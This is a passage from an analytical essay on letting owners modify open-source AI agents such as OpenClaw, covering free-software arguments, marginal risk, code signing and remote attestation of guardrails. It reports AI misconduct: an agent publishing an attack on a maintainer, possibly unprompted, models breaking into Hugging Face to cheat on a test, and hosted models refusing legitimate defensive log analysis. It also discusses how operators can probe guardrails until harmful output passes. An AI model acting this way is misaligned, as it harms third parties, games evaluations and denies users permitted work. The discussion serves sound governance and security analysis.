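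A few days before the change, a small DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires, and Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* expressed surprise that DJI would now make unlawful flights easier. But the collision happened while the old system was still in use. Investigators traced the drone to its pilot, who pleaded guilty. The case supports DJI's point about enforcement, although a prosecution comes too late to prevent a crash. A warning also gives less protection than a refusal against a pilot who is careless rather than malicious.

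### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who is at risk | Barriers outside the software the owner edits | Whether misuse can be traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi routers | Other users of the radio band | Controls in the radio hardware, on some models | Often, because engineers can locate a transmitter |
| openpilot | The driver, passengers and other road users | The panda, unless the owner edits that too; the car's own limits; the driver's brake pedal | Usually, after a crash, through the car and its driver |
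| Home-built insulin systems | The user, sometimes a child | Limits set in the pump itself | Hardly matters, since the user is usually the person harmed |
| DJI drones | Aircraft and people on the ground | Aviation law, enforced partly through Remote ID | Often, if the drone broadcasts its identity or someone recovers it |
| Open-source agents | The operator and third parties | The model provider and the services the agent uses | Often difficult |

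Editable limits caused the least trouble where owners mainly risked harming themselves. When other people were at risk, the most useful protections were those the edit didn't affect, such as the car's own safety limits or a law that authorities could enforce against an identifiable pilot. But none of these cases provides a good count of how many owners removed a limit and then harmed someone else.

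The router and drone cases also show that manufacturers can change a limit without any edit by the owner. TP-Link blocked far more than the FCC required, and DJI removed a restriction that many people relied on. Third parties had no say in either decision. An agent's developer can likewise change the default settings for everyone who installs the next update.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

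Edited router firmware or a weakened fork of openpilot costs nothing to copy, but each copy needs a physical device to do any harm. Someone with a dangerous openpilot fork can drive only one compatible car at a time. An agent's operator can start a hundred more copies on rented servers, limited mainly by the cost of the servers and the model.

The physical devices also do only a few things, which makes their limits easier to define. A laboratory can measure whether a router exceeds its permitted power, and comma.ai can calculate how far a car moves sideways in 0.9 seconds. Some limits on agents are also easy to measure, such as a cap on messages per hour or money spent per day. But a cap of one article a day wouldn't have helped Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer attacked by the agent MJ Rathbun, because a single article did the damage. A check would have had to recognise that the article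 was an unfair attack, which is much harder than counting articles.

It is also harder to find a safe fallback for an agent. comma.ai can say that doing nothing is always a safe option for openpilot, because a driver is at the wheel, ready to take over. An agent that stops halfway through moving someone's files may leave them in a mess, and its operator may be asleep. Still, stopping is usually the better choice when the next step is to send or delete something.

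A driver who disables openpilot's monitoring could be hurt in a crash. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator risked very little by comparison. DJI could argue that its built-in limit was no longer needed because Remote ID gave the authorities another way to find the pilot. Agent developers can't yet make that argument because agents have no widely used equivalent.

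## Reasons for and against letting owners modify their agents

People argued about who should control a computer's software long before AI agents existed. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, began work on a free operating system called GNU in 1983 and founded the Free Software Foundation two years later. By "free" he means that users can change and share the software, whatever its price.

### Control over one's own tools

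The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have. Their numbers start at zero because the project added the most basic freedom after numbering the others.

- Freedom 0 is to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1 is to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2 is to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3 is to pass on copies of your changed version.

The GNU Project argues that users must be able to change a program. If they can't decide what it does, the developer decides for them and so gains power over everyone who depends on it, which the GNU Project considers unjust. A developer who listens to complaints is not a substitute, because freedom means more than being able to "beg or threaten someone else who decides for you", according to the GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3*.

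A free program may contain built-in limits. According to the GNU Project, code that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs does not violate freedom 0, because users can remove that code. But a program is not free if its licence allows only changes that somebody else considers improvements. A licence that forbade operators to remove an agent's safety limits would therefore make the agent nonfree, however sensible the limits were. A free licence may require people to rename modified versions, so comma.ai's rule that some openpilot forks lose the trademark seems compatible with the four freedoms.

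Some companies used free software and still kept control of it. TiVo's digital video recorders ran free software, but only versions with an authorised cryptographic signature. Owners could edit the code but couldn't run their edited version on the recorder they had bought. Critics called this tivoization.

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), or GPLv3, prohibits tivoization in consumer products. A company that sells a device containing GPLv3 software must give the buyer whatever is needed to install a modified version, including any cryptographic keys. The device must not stop working just because the owner changed the software, but the company can stop providing support and updates. The rule doesn't apply if nobody can change the software, for instance because it is stored in read-only memory. The foundation objects only when a manufacturer keeps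 the ability to change the software but denies it to the owner.

The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains why the rule covers only consumer products. Some companies and governments had told the foundation they preferred not to control their own specialised systems. The foundation also left out medical implants because there may be legitimate safety rules against "inexpert and reckless modifications", although it planned to campaign for implants that users could modify. So even these advocates accepted that safety might sometimes justify a restriction, in a case where the user is the person most at risk.

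Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, kept it under version 2 of the GPL. *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) describes this as a trade-off, because if Linux had required companies to let owners install modified versions, much of the industry might have moved to other software and stopped funding Linux. At the end of 2025, a US judge ruled in a case against the television maker Vizio that version 2 does not require companies to hand over signing keys. Torvalds also doubted that a licence could identify harmful uses of signing. Slides from the foss-north conference quote him as seeing no sane way to tell "good" signers from "bad" ones.

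OpenClaw's MIT licence doesn't prohibit tivoization, the practice of selling devices that run open-source software but block altered copies of it. A company could sell a small home computer that runs OpenClaw and blocks altered copies, and a buyer who wanted to run one would need another machine.

An owner's control matters more with an agent than with most programs, because an agent holds its owner's credentials and speaks in the owner's name. A word processor that secretly served its maker's interests could spy on its user, but it couldn't negotiate on the user's behalf. Suppose an agent is told to book the cheapest flight, but its developer has a deal with one airline. If the agent favours that airline, the owner pays the difference in price, and the booking looks to the airline like an ordinary customer's choice.

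Stallman, in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, proposes that a loyal computer runs whatever software its user installs and lets that software do what its code says. Loyalty is more complicated for an agent, because it can receive instructions from its developer, its operator and any email it reads. When these conflict, the operator needs a way to make their own instructions take priority. An open harness partly helps, because the operator can read and delete the developer's instructions. However, the operator can't use it to see what preferences a provider has trained into a hosted model.

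An agent's access to its owner's credentials makes its loyalty important to the owner, but that access also makes the agent more dangerous to everyone else. An agent that always follows its operator would write a fraudulent email as readily as an honest one. Loyalty to the operator is a good way to resolve conflicts between the operator and the developer, but it doesn't protect the person who receives the email.

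### Security and repair

Every large program has faults, and its developer cannot find them all or know what each user needs. People who can read and change the code can look for faults, fix them without waiting for the developer, and keep the program working after the developer loses interest. In the Vizio case, the Software Freedom Conservancy argued that developers with the source code could maintain televisions the company no longer supported. Corbet adds that they could remove the features that track what people watch.

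Operators can also use this freedom to make limits stricter. A law firm might change its agent so that it sends nothing outside the firm without a partner's approval, and delete the preset that turns approvals off. If the developer had locked the code to protect the original limits, the firm couldn't add its own.

An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of open models an example of safety filters blocking defensive work. An AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands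 and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attacker data left the company. Hugging Face didn't name the hosted models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the intrusion while looking for information to help them cheat on a test.

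In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues that open models make defence easier and increase safety. He generalises from a case in which a closed model carried out an attack, other closed models failed to help the defenders, and an open model assisted them. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but he would put more emphasis on responsible use because, he says, whether a hammer helps or harms depends more on its user than on how it was made.

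Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems before an incident. That is good advice, but it supports a narrower claim than Ng's. An attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 as easily. The episode also has little to do with editing a harness, since the refusals came from the providers' servers and Hugging Face didn't report altering the model it used instead. Providers could verify security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, but the providers would then decide who counts as a defender, and the logs would still leave the teams' own systems.

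Ng describes a case closer to open-source agents in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He and a colleague had released an open-source agent called OpenWorker, and his team wanted to check its code for security flaws. They tried Claude Code with the Fable 5 model and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, but one stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team then ran the review with OpenWorker and two open-weight models. Ng was promoting his own product, and he doesn't report what flaws the review found. But his complaint is reasonable, because attackers can examine published code whether or not the developer's tools will review it.

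The argument from repair relies on the competence of the people making changes. In a comment under Corbet's article, an engineer who had worked on potentially dangerous products said manufacturers test them at every level, and doubted that owners would be as thorough. The engineer suggested separating the safety functions from the rest, much as openpilot does, but requiring secret keys to change them. If an agent's approval check were locked this way, the law firm would need the key holder's cooperation to make it stricter.

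### Concentration of power

Whoever holds such keys has some power over everyone who uses the product. That power was the main issue in a dispute that began around 2002, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies were promoting "trusted computing". Their plans included a chip that records a fingerprint of the software a PC loads and releases certain encryption keys only if the fingerprint matches. With further hardware and software, the PC could also prove to a distant company which programs it was running.

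In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because he expected companies to use it to make people's computers disobey them. A company could stop a PC from playing music in an unapproved player. It could also issue new rules making an embarrassing document unreadable, even to the person who wrote it.

Ross Anderson (2003) made a more economic argument in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*. Anderson was a security engineer at Cambridge, not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study. He imagined a law firm that has received protected documents from a thousand clients. To switch to a rival word processor, the firm would need a digital certificate from every client, so it would stay with its current supplier, which could then raise its prices. He also warned that control over the whole system would amount to making everyone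 use the same bank or the same lawyer.

David Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, replied to an earlier version of Anderson's paper. Safford worked at IBM Research but gave the views as his own. He argued that critics had confused the TCPA chip with Microsoft's much larger plans. The chip couldn't decide which programs ran, and owners could turn it off. It protected their private keys from viruses, but it wasn't built to resist physical attack by the owner, as a chip for enforcing copy protection would need to be. Safford disliked copy protection himself, but he thought it absurd to condemn a security tool because somebody could put it to bad use, which was the reasoning governments had used when they tried to ban encryption.

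Safford was largely right about the chip that existed when he wrote. Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive monitor, while the earlier version described it as taking control when the computer started. Stallman conceded in a 2015 postscript that the chips then in PCs were not dangerous. But in 2022 he added that newer hardware could prove to others what a computer was running, and that Google was already checking whether phones ran an official version of Android. Some banking apps no longer worked on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Owners can still choose modified software, but it is a poor choice if it means losing access to their bank. Critics of trusted computing had worried about this kind of pressure, even if they were wrong about some of the hardware.

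If banks, shops and mail companies dealt only with approved agents, whoever approved them could favour its own products or exclude a rival's model. The law firm in Anderson's example would find it as hard to change agents as to change word processors. A public body with an appeals process might be safer than a software company in that role, but it would still be a single point of control.

Letting all owners modify their agents keeps a few companies from holding all the control. It also gives more people the power to do harm, and those who might be harmed have no more say over a thousand anonymous operators than over one large company. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a stronger argument against letting a few companies control agents than against having any restrictions on them.

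### People who never agreed to the risk

An operator's right to control their own tools doesn't seem enough to justify removing a limit that protects strangers, because the operator can't accept a risk on the strangers' behalf. Most people would say the same about a factory owner who takes the filter off a chimney.

Supporters of free software can reply that the four freedoms restrict what a developer may put in a licence, and that the law still applies to what people do with the program. For example, the GNU Project says a free licence must not make people obey export controls as a condition of using the software, but it acknowledges that developers can't override those controls. Another reader of Corbet's article similarly hoped that some rule outside copyright would stop people from hacking an airliner.

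That division of labour is fair as long as the law can find the person responsible. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, came forward only anonymously. Ng's comparison to a hammer is also imperfect, because a hammer does nothing on its own, whereas MJ Rathbun may have published its attack without anyone ordering it. In that case, the operator may have been careless but did not quite "use" the agent to attack Shambaugh.

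### Release cannot be undone

A developer who discovers a danger in an agent after publishing its code can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have, whereas a company that rents out a closed agent from its own servers can withdraw it. The obstacle to recall is partly legal, because the GNU Project requires the four freedoms to be permanent and irrevocable for anyone who does nothing wrong, and GPLv3 includes a term for this.

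A developer who isn't sure whether an agent is dangerous has good reason to wait, because they can still publish the code later but can't take it back once it's out. While they wait, though, people go without the tool and outside programmers can't find its faults. The permanence of published code also protects users. If a new owner bought the project and filled the agent with advertising, everyone could keep using the last good version.

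What the developer publishes also affects how permanent a release is. Downloaded weights don't need upkeep, but a harness does, because mail services and model providers keep changing how programs connect to them. An abandoned fork of a harness may therefore stop working after a while.

Copying makes a mistaken release more serious, because a fork without the limit can spread quickly. Repairs spread in the same way, as supporters of open code often point out. But a message cap protects strangers from spam only if nearly every operator keeps it, because operators who install a better cap can't protect a stranger from one who deletes it. The case for letting owners modify their agents is stronger for limits that protect the operator, because each operator who installs a repair benefits directly.

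### What openness adds

None of these dangers tells us much until we know what people could do anyway. The marginal-risk test asks how much harm a release adds to what people could already cause by other means:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to run a scam that requires writing to many strangers. Some would succeed with the tools they already have.

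| Invented case | Succeed with existing tools | Succeed if the agent is also available | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that often loses track of its task | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| A far more capable agent, with nothing like it available | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| The same capable agent, when a similar one is already public | 380 | 400 | 20 |

The first agent accounts for only 10 of the 110 scams, since the other 100 would have happened without it. The capable agent in the second case adds a great deal of harm, while the identical agent in the third adds little. The harm an agent adds therefore depends on what else is available as well as on the agent itself, and it can change within months.

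Letting owners modify today's harnesses probably adds little risk from people who can program. OpenClaw's prototype took only an hour to build, and a programmer who wants an agent without approval prompts could write a basic one in perhaps the same time, so withholding OpenClaw's code wouldn't stop them. It might stop people who can't program, although a coding agent could now write a simple harness for many of them.

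This could change as models improve. Deleting the approval prompt makes little difference to anyone else if the agent gets stuck after ten minutes, but it matters much more if the agent can work unattended all weekend, find its own targets and recover from errors. A developer who tested an agent's marginal risk with one model would need to test it again when operators could connect a better one.

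The test can miss harm that builds up across releases if developers apply it to one release at a time. If twenty agents come out one after another and each adds 15 successful scams, the total rises from 100 to 400, yet each developer can truthfully say that their agent added little to what was already public. Catching this would require comparing each new agent with a fixed starting point as well as with the most recent competing agent.

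The same comparison should apply to benefits. GLM-5.2 saved Hugging Face days over slower methods and let it keep the data in-house, but the analysis would have been possible without it. A few days can matter a great deal during an attack. But other open-weight models might have done the job too, so the benefit of having GLM-5.2 in particular was smaller than the benefit of having any open model at all.

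### Modifying an agent and operating it

One possible compromise between leaving agents unrestricted and locking them is to let people modify any agent but limit where they can operate some of the modified ones. Many countries have similar rules for cars. People can take the lights off a car and drive it around their own field, but they need working lights, registration and insurance to drive it on a public road.

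Free-software licences can already set conditions on modified software that is used publicly or connected to a network. The GNU Project insists that people can change a program for private use without telling anyone, but accepts licences that make them release the source of versions they put into public use. GPLv3 also lets network providers refuse a modified device if the modification itself "materially and adversely affects the operation of the network" or breaks the network's rules and protocols. The Free Software Foundation said it kept the second condition general so that providers could develop reasonable policies that still respected the right to modify. The engineer who commented on Corbet's article also wanted to limit modification of potentially hazardous devices that people routinely operate in public places.

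It is hard to say when an owner's changes to an agent affect only the owner. An operator could delete every safety limit without affecting anyone else if the agent ran a local model on a disconnected computer with a made-up mailbox. But people want agents that connect to the outside world, and an agent that can send email can reach anyone with an address. Even one that only reads its owner's email handles other people's messages, which it may pass on to a model provider.

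Workable rules for modifying agents would have to depend on what an agent can affect rather than where it runs. An isolated virtual machine seems private, but the agent MJ Rathbun could publish its article from one. Perhaps an operator could test any modification with fake accounts, use a moderately modified agent on their own files, and face the strictest rules when the agent writes to strangers or spends money.

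Enforcement is also harder than on the roads. A driver has to take a car off private land and onto a public road, where a police officer can see that it has no lights. An operator can connect a modified agent to a real mailbox by changing one setting, and its first message will look like any other. Agents also have no equivalent of a number plate to identify who runs them.

One way the services that agents use could enforce the line is to judge agents by what they do, as a mail company does when it limits how many messages an account can send. This leaves operators free to change the code and requires no central list of approved agents. However, a service can act only on what it can recognise, and a rule about the network's operation would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's article.

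Services could also admit only agents that run approved code. In principle, this would stop a dangerous modification before it did anything. But it would also shut out the law firm whose only change was to require more approvals, much as some banking apps exclude GrapheneOS because it isn't an official version of Android. Stallman rejects such checks altogether. He thinks a computer should do nothing to help others tell which code its owner is running or how the owner has changed it.

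His position rules out the check that would tell a service about a deleted limit before the agent caused harm. A less strict view would allow these checks for a few high-risk activities, such as moving large sums of money, and leave ordinary messages to rules about behaviour. Services would then need a list that included modified versions with equal or stricter limits, and someone would have to test those versions. Services would also need evidence, beyond the operator's word, of what an agent was running.

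## Signed builds and remote attestation

A mail company that wants to admit only agents with a working message cap cannot tell from an incoming message whether the operator has deleted the cap. It needs evidence that the operator cannot easily fake. Developers already sign their releases to show that a download is genuine, but signatures mostly protect the operator. Remote attestation, in which hardware reports which program a machine has loaded, is closer to what the company needs, though it is expensive and proves less than people might hope.

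### How signing works

To sign a release, a developer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash.

The developer then combines the hash with a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature. Each private key has a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. If F is the release file and H the hash function, the developer publishes F together with

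s = Sign(private key, H(F)).

An operator who downloads a file F′ computes H(F′) and uses the public key to check that s belongs to that hash.

Suppose an attacker breaks into a download server and replaces an agent with a copy that steals passwords. The altered file has a different hash, so the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't make a valid new one without the private key. An operator who checks the signature with the right public key will notice the change. But if the operator got the key from the same server as the file, the attacker could have replaced both.

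A file with a valid signature can still be harmful. An attacker published a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, after taking over a maintainer's logged-in session. The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that a signed record of the release's origin would have named the maintainer, because the attacker was acting as them. The malicious version reached the automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps.

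### Public logs and reproducible builds

Developers can lose a private key or have it stolen, so many open-source projects now sign through Sigstore, a free service that doesn't require them to keep one. The developer, or an automated build, proves its identity and receives a certificate that soon expires. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Eclipse SW360's *Release Signing* describes how the project uses Sigstore to link each of its software images to the GitHub workflow that built it.

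If installers accept only signatures that appear in the log, an attacker can't quietly give one victim a specially signed copy. The entry is public, so the real developer has a chance to spot a release they never made. Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, says in its developer documentation that such a record proves who published a package and when, but warns that it "does not guarantee code safety".

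These records also help only if the installer refuses files that lack them. Trail of Bits' *A peek into build provenance for Homebrew* (2024) describes this problem at Homebrew, a package manager used mostly on Macs. Homebrew had many older packages with no record of how they were built. If the installer had checked records only where they existed, an attacker could have stripped the record from a new package and passed the package off as an old one. Rebuilding all the old packages was impractical because the build tools had changed too much. Instead, the engineers created records for the old packages, signed by a separate source, so that the installer could expect one for every package.

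A signature also doesn't show that the developer built the download from the published source. If malware on the build machine inserts a back door, the developer may unknowingly sign the result. Reproducible builds address this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then independently compile the source and compare hashes with the official download. This takes some effort, since build tools often insert details such as the date or a folder name into the file. As an alternative, *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes compiling the program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents.

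All of these methods depend on the operator wanting the genuine program. If an operator deletes the message cap and builds an altered copy, an ordinary computer will still run it. The copy won't match the developer's signature, but only the operator would have checked the signature.

### What OpenClaw signs

OpenClaw's developers sign each release tag, the label that marks a version of the source code. According to OpenClaw's *Release policy*, their publication system checks this signature before it fetches the code and rejects any tag without a valid one. The developers never replace a published version or tag, so every fix gets a new version number. They sign the Mac app and other native apps in a separate process, which may finish after the Gateway is released.

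Anyone who builds the Mac app from source signs it with their own identity, so an app can have a valid signature without being the official one. The build script described in OpenClaw's *macOS signing* looks for a signing certificate on the builder's machine and picks one if it finds several. A builder without a certificate can choose an "ad hoc" signature, which doesn't identify anyone. Its main drawback is that permissions such as microphone access are lost after each rebuild. A fork called openskynet includes a copy of OpenClaw's instructions for releasing the Mac app, and the signing command has a blank for the developer's name. Anyone who publishes a fork can fill in their own name, whichever safety limits they have removed.

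OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that for a while OpenClaw could install plugin archives from the ClawHub marketplace without enforcing any check that the files were intact. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* now says that a plugin's record may include a hash for checking the download. Skills come with a Skill Card, which states who published the skill, where it came from and what a security scan found. OpenClaw says that ClawHub verifies these details instead of relying on the publisher's description. OpenClaw's documentation also describes a command that operators can use to look up an installed skill in its source marketplace and see whether it passed.

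These checks are for operators who want to know what they are installing. They are well worth having because researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026.

### Devices that run only signed code

Signatures can restrict a device's owner if the device only runs software with an approved signature. iPhones work roughly this way, and so did the TiVo recorders that free-software advocates objected to. The restriction comes from the signature check, which the manufacturer controls and has made hard for the owner to remove.

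Macs are less strict. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, an app from outside the App Store needs a certificate issued by Apple and must pass Apple's notarisation to run under the default settings. The owner can change those settings.

OpenClaw runs on ordinary computers, so its developers couldn't impose such a lock without help from whoever makes the hardware or operating system. The lock also wouldn't cover much of what determines an agent's behaviour. A Mac could verify every compiled file in OpenClaw and still run a plugin that removes an approval prompt. OpenClaw's Mac app contains a runtime, a program that executes JavaScript, and the developers switched off a macOS check on the compiled libraries it loads. They concluded that the check was "not a meaningful security boundary" there because the runtime already runs arbitrary plugin code and starts other programs.

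The altered instructions of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, were in a text file, so changing them didn't even require a plugin. A lock that covered that file would stop owners from telling their own agents how to behave.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone else find out which program the operator is running, but doesn't restrict what the operator can run. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that this information comes from the chip, not from the person operating the hardware.

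Suppose the mail company wants to check an agent that runs in a TEE on a rented server. As the program loads, before it runs, the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The platform has a signing key that neither the program nor the operator can read. The manufacturer or cloud company has certified that key, so the mail company can recognise signatures made with it.

The mail company sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before. The platform returns a signed statement containing the measurement, the challenge and possibly some other data:

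σ = Sign(platform key, (m, n, d)),

where m is the measurement, n the challenge and d the other data, such as a hash of a message the agent has just written. Without n, an operator could record a statement from a genuine agent on Monday, switch to an altered one, and send Monday's statement again on Tuesday.

The mail company is the verifier, the party that decides what to allow. It checks the signature, confirms that n is the number it sent, and looks for m in its list of acceptable measurements. If the agent is open source and its build is reproducible, the company can compile the code itself to find out what m should be. Although publishing the source makes a limit easier to delete, it also helps outsiders check that the limit is there.

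An edited version has a different measurement, and the operator can't make the platform sign the old one.

The attestation statement covers only what the platform measured, which may leave out settings, plugins and instruction files. The mail company would learn little about approval prompts from proof that a machine had loaded the official OpenClaw code, since they are off by default. Attestation also can't show that a person rather than a script answered the agent's approval prompts.

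### OpenClaw inside an enclave

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version of this for OpenClaw. They considered an operator who offers an agent to the public and claims that it has a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers. The public can't tell whether the operator has skipped or altered the guardrail, and the operator may not want to reveal the agent's prompts to prove that the guardrail is running unaltered.

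Their solution is to measure only a wrapper, a program that contains the open-source guardrail and surrounds the agent. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The wrapper loads first, and Amazon's system measures it. The operator's private agent then loads inside the wrapper and is not measured, so the agent's prompts stay secret.

Inside the enclave, OpenClaw can reach only the wrapper's small local server. This server applies the guardrail as it forwards requests to the real model, which was GPT-5.1 in the experiments. The design largely meets the 1972 Air Force study's requirements that a security check always run and resist tampering, even by the operator.

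When the agent answers a question, the enclave can sign a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Anyone with the wrapper's source code can check the statement without contacting the operator.

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The check detected every change, which is good evidence that they implemented the cryptography correctly. The trials did not test the check against a skilled attacker, since the researchers only changed things that the measurement, signature or hash directly covers.

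The two guardrails tested were Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that looks for harmful content, and Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web. Running in the enclave made everything slower.

| Task | Ordinary server (ms) | Enclave (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 | 547 | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer, harmful-content test | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 | 20,408 | 27.8% |
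| Writing the answer, factual test | 1,930 | 2,408 | 24.8% |

Creating a signed statement took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. Someone chatting with a bot would hardly notice these delays. They would notice the fact check, but it was already slow without the enclave.

The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $138 over 30 days. A small server that can run OpenClaw normally costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 over the same period. The enclave costs more mostly because the whole system inside it has to fit in memory. A business might pay this to win customers' trust, but people who run an assistant for their own email have little reason to.

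### Why this doesn't prove that the agent is safe

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise a proof-of-guardrail as a proof of safety. One reason is that a guardrail makes mistakes even when it runs exactly as published, so an agent could present a valid proof alongside a harmful answer that the guardrail had missed. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 59% of the content it flagged was actually unsafe. Together, these figures give an F1 score of only 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. Loki did better at spotting false claims, with a score of 0.76.

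The operator may also look for ways around the guardrail. Verifiers need its source code to know what the measurement should be, so the operator can study the same code and try prompts until a harmful answer gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users. The operator can no longer simply delete the guardrail, but an operator who wants to deceive people has a good reason to do the extra work.

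The unmeasured agent is another weak point. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it might be able to interfere with the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators add only files that can't execute, such as prompts. This would strengthen the guarantee but exclude skills that contain code, and much of OpenClaw's usefulness comes from running code.

Some of the work also took place outside the enclave, since GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on other companies' servers. The wrapper's code shows which services it contacts, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the real ones, but a verifier still has to trust those services to behave properly.

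In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, someone asked the agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched cryptocurrency. The agent advised against it and supplied a proof that the advice had passed through the guardrail. The signed statement in this version covered only the answer, so it couldn't show what the agent had been replying to. Including the question, as the main design does, would fix this.

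The person on Telegram could ask for a proof because they had chosen to deal with the bot. Shambaugh had no such choice, and the operator of MJ Rathbun could publish an article about him without proving anything. Readers were unlikely to ask for a proof, so the site hosting the article would have to require one to protect someone in his position.

### Proving other things about an agent

People can also use attestation to learn about the model behind an agent. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an auditor to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company that owns it. Both sides first check that the enclave is running the agreed program, then encrypt their files with keys that only the enclave can recover. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model, the test code and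 the test data to the score. It can later prove to a user that an answer came from the model with that score.

The researchers tested the idea on a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Inside the enclave, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Most of that gap comes from the compression, since the compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave.

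Their prototype was expensive to run. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar server without one and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper gives the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of graphics processors, but the second figure seems to compare the two kinds of processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The researchers expect newer graphics processors with built-in TEEs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

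Google DeepMind has begun to use a similar approach. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The partners couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the partners' questions. Google owned the model and ran the cloud service that kept the weights and questions hidden, so the partners still depended on Google to some extent.

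An audit of this kind helps someone choose a model, but it doesn't cover the harness. An operator could connect a model with an excellent score to a harness that has no message cap.

Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks more of the agent itself than Proof-of-Guardrail does. Each organisation issues certificates to its agents and can record the approved model, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). Before an agent acts, ATI compares what is running with the approved version. Unlike Proof-of-Guardrail, it would detect that someone had deleted a line telling the agent to ask first, provided that the line was in the approved prompt.

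Nguyen and Husain simulated eight universities with agents for admissions, student records and financial aid, though most of the security tests used only two organisations. They tried 14 kinds of attack on five models. Switching on all of ATI's blocking checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The configuration checks made the biggest difference when someone replaced the model, raising the share stopped from zero to 100%. Without those checks, the new model did the job. For altered system prompts, the share stopped rose from 27% to 100%.

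Those results are less relevant to a dishonest operator than they sound. The simulation ran as one process on one computer, and its checks compared hashes inside that process. They did not measure the machine underneath, and no separate party received a signed report. The simulated receiving organisation checked the configuration of its own agent, not that of the agent contacting it. The software that Nguyen and Husain released sends a report to the other organisation, but the report comes from the caller's machine. They acknowledge that the software can't detect a false report from a compromised machine. An operator who controls the machine can falsify the report at least as easily as an intruder who has compromised it.

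ATI is therefore better suited to organisations that want to catch accidents or unauthorised prompt changes by employees. Nguyen and Husain suggest adding hardware attestation, which would make the reports much harder to fake.

| System | What it measures | Where the measurement comes from | What a valid result tells the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The guardrail and its wrapper | Amazon's enclave system | This answer passed through this guardrail |
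| Schnabl and colleagues | The model, test code and test data | Amazon's enclave system | This model got this score |
| Nguyen and Husain | The model, tools and system prompt | The agent's own process or machine | The agent has its approved configuration, if the machine is honest |

### Claude Code's client check

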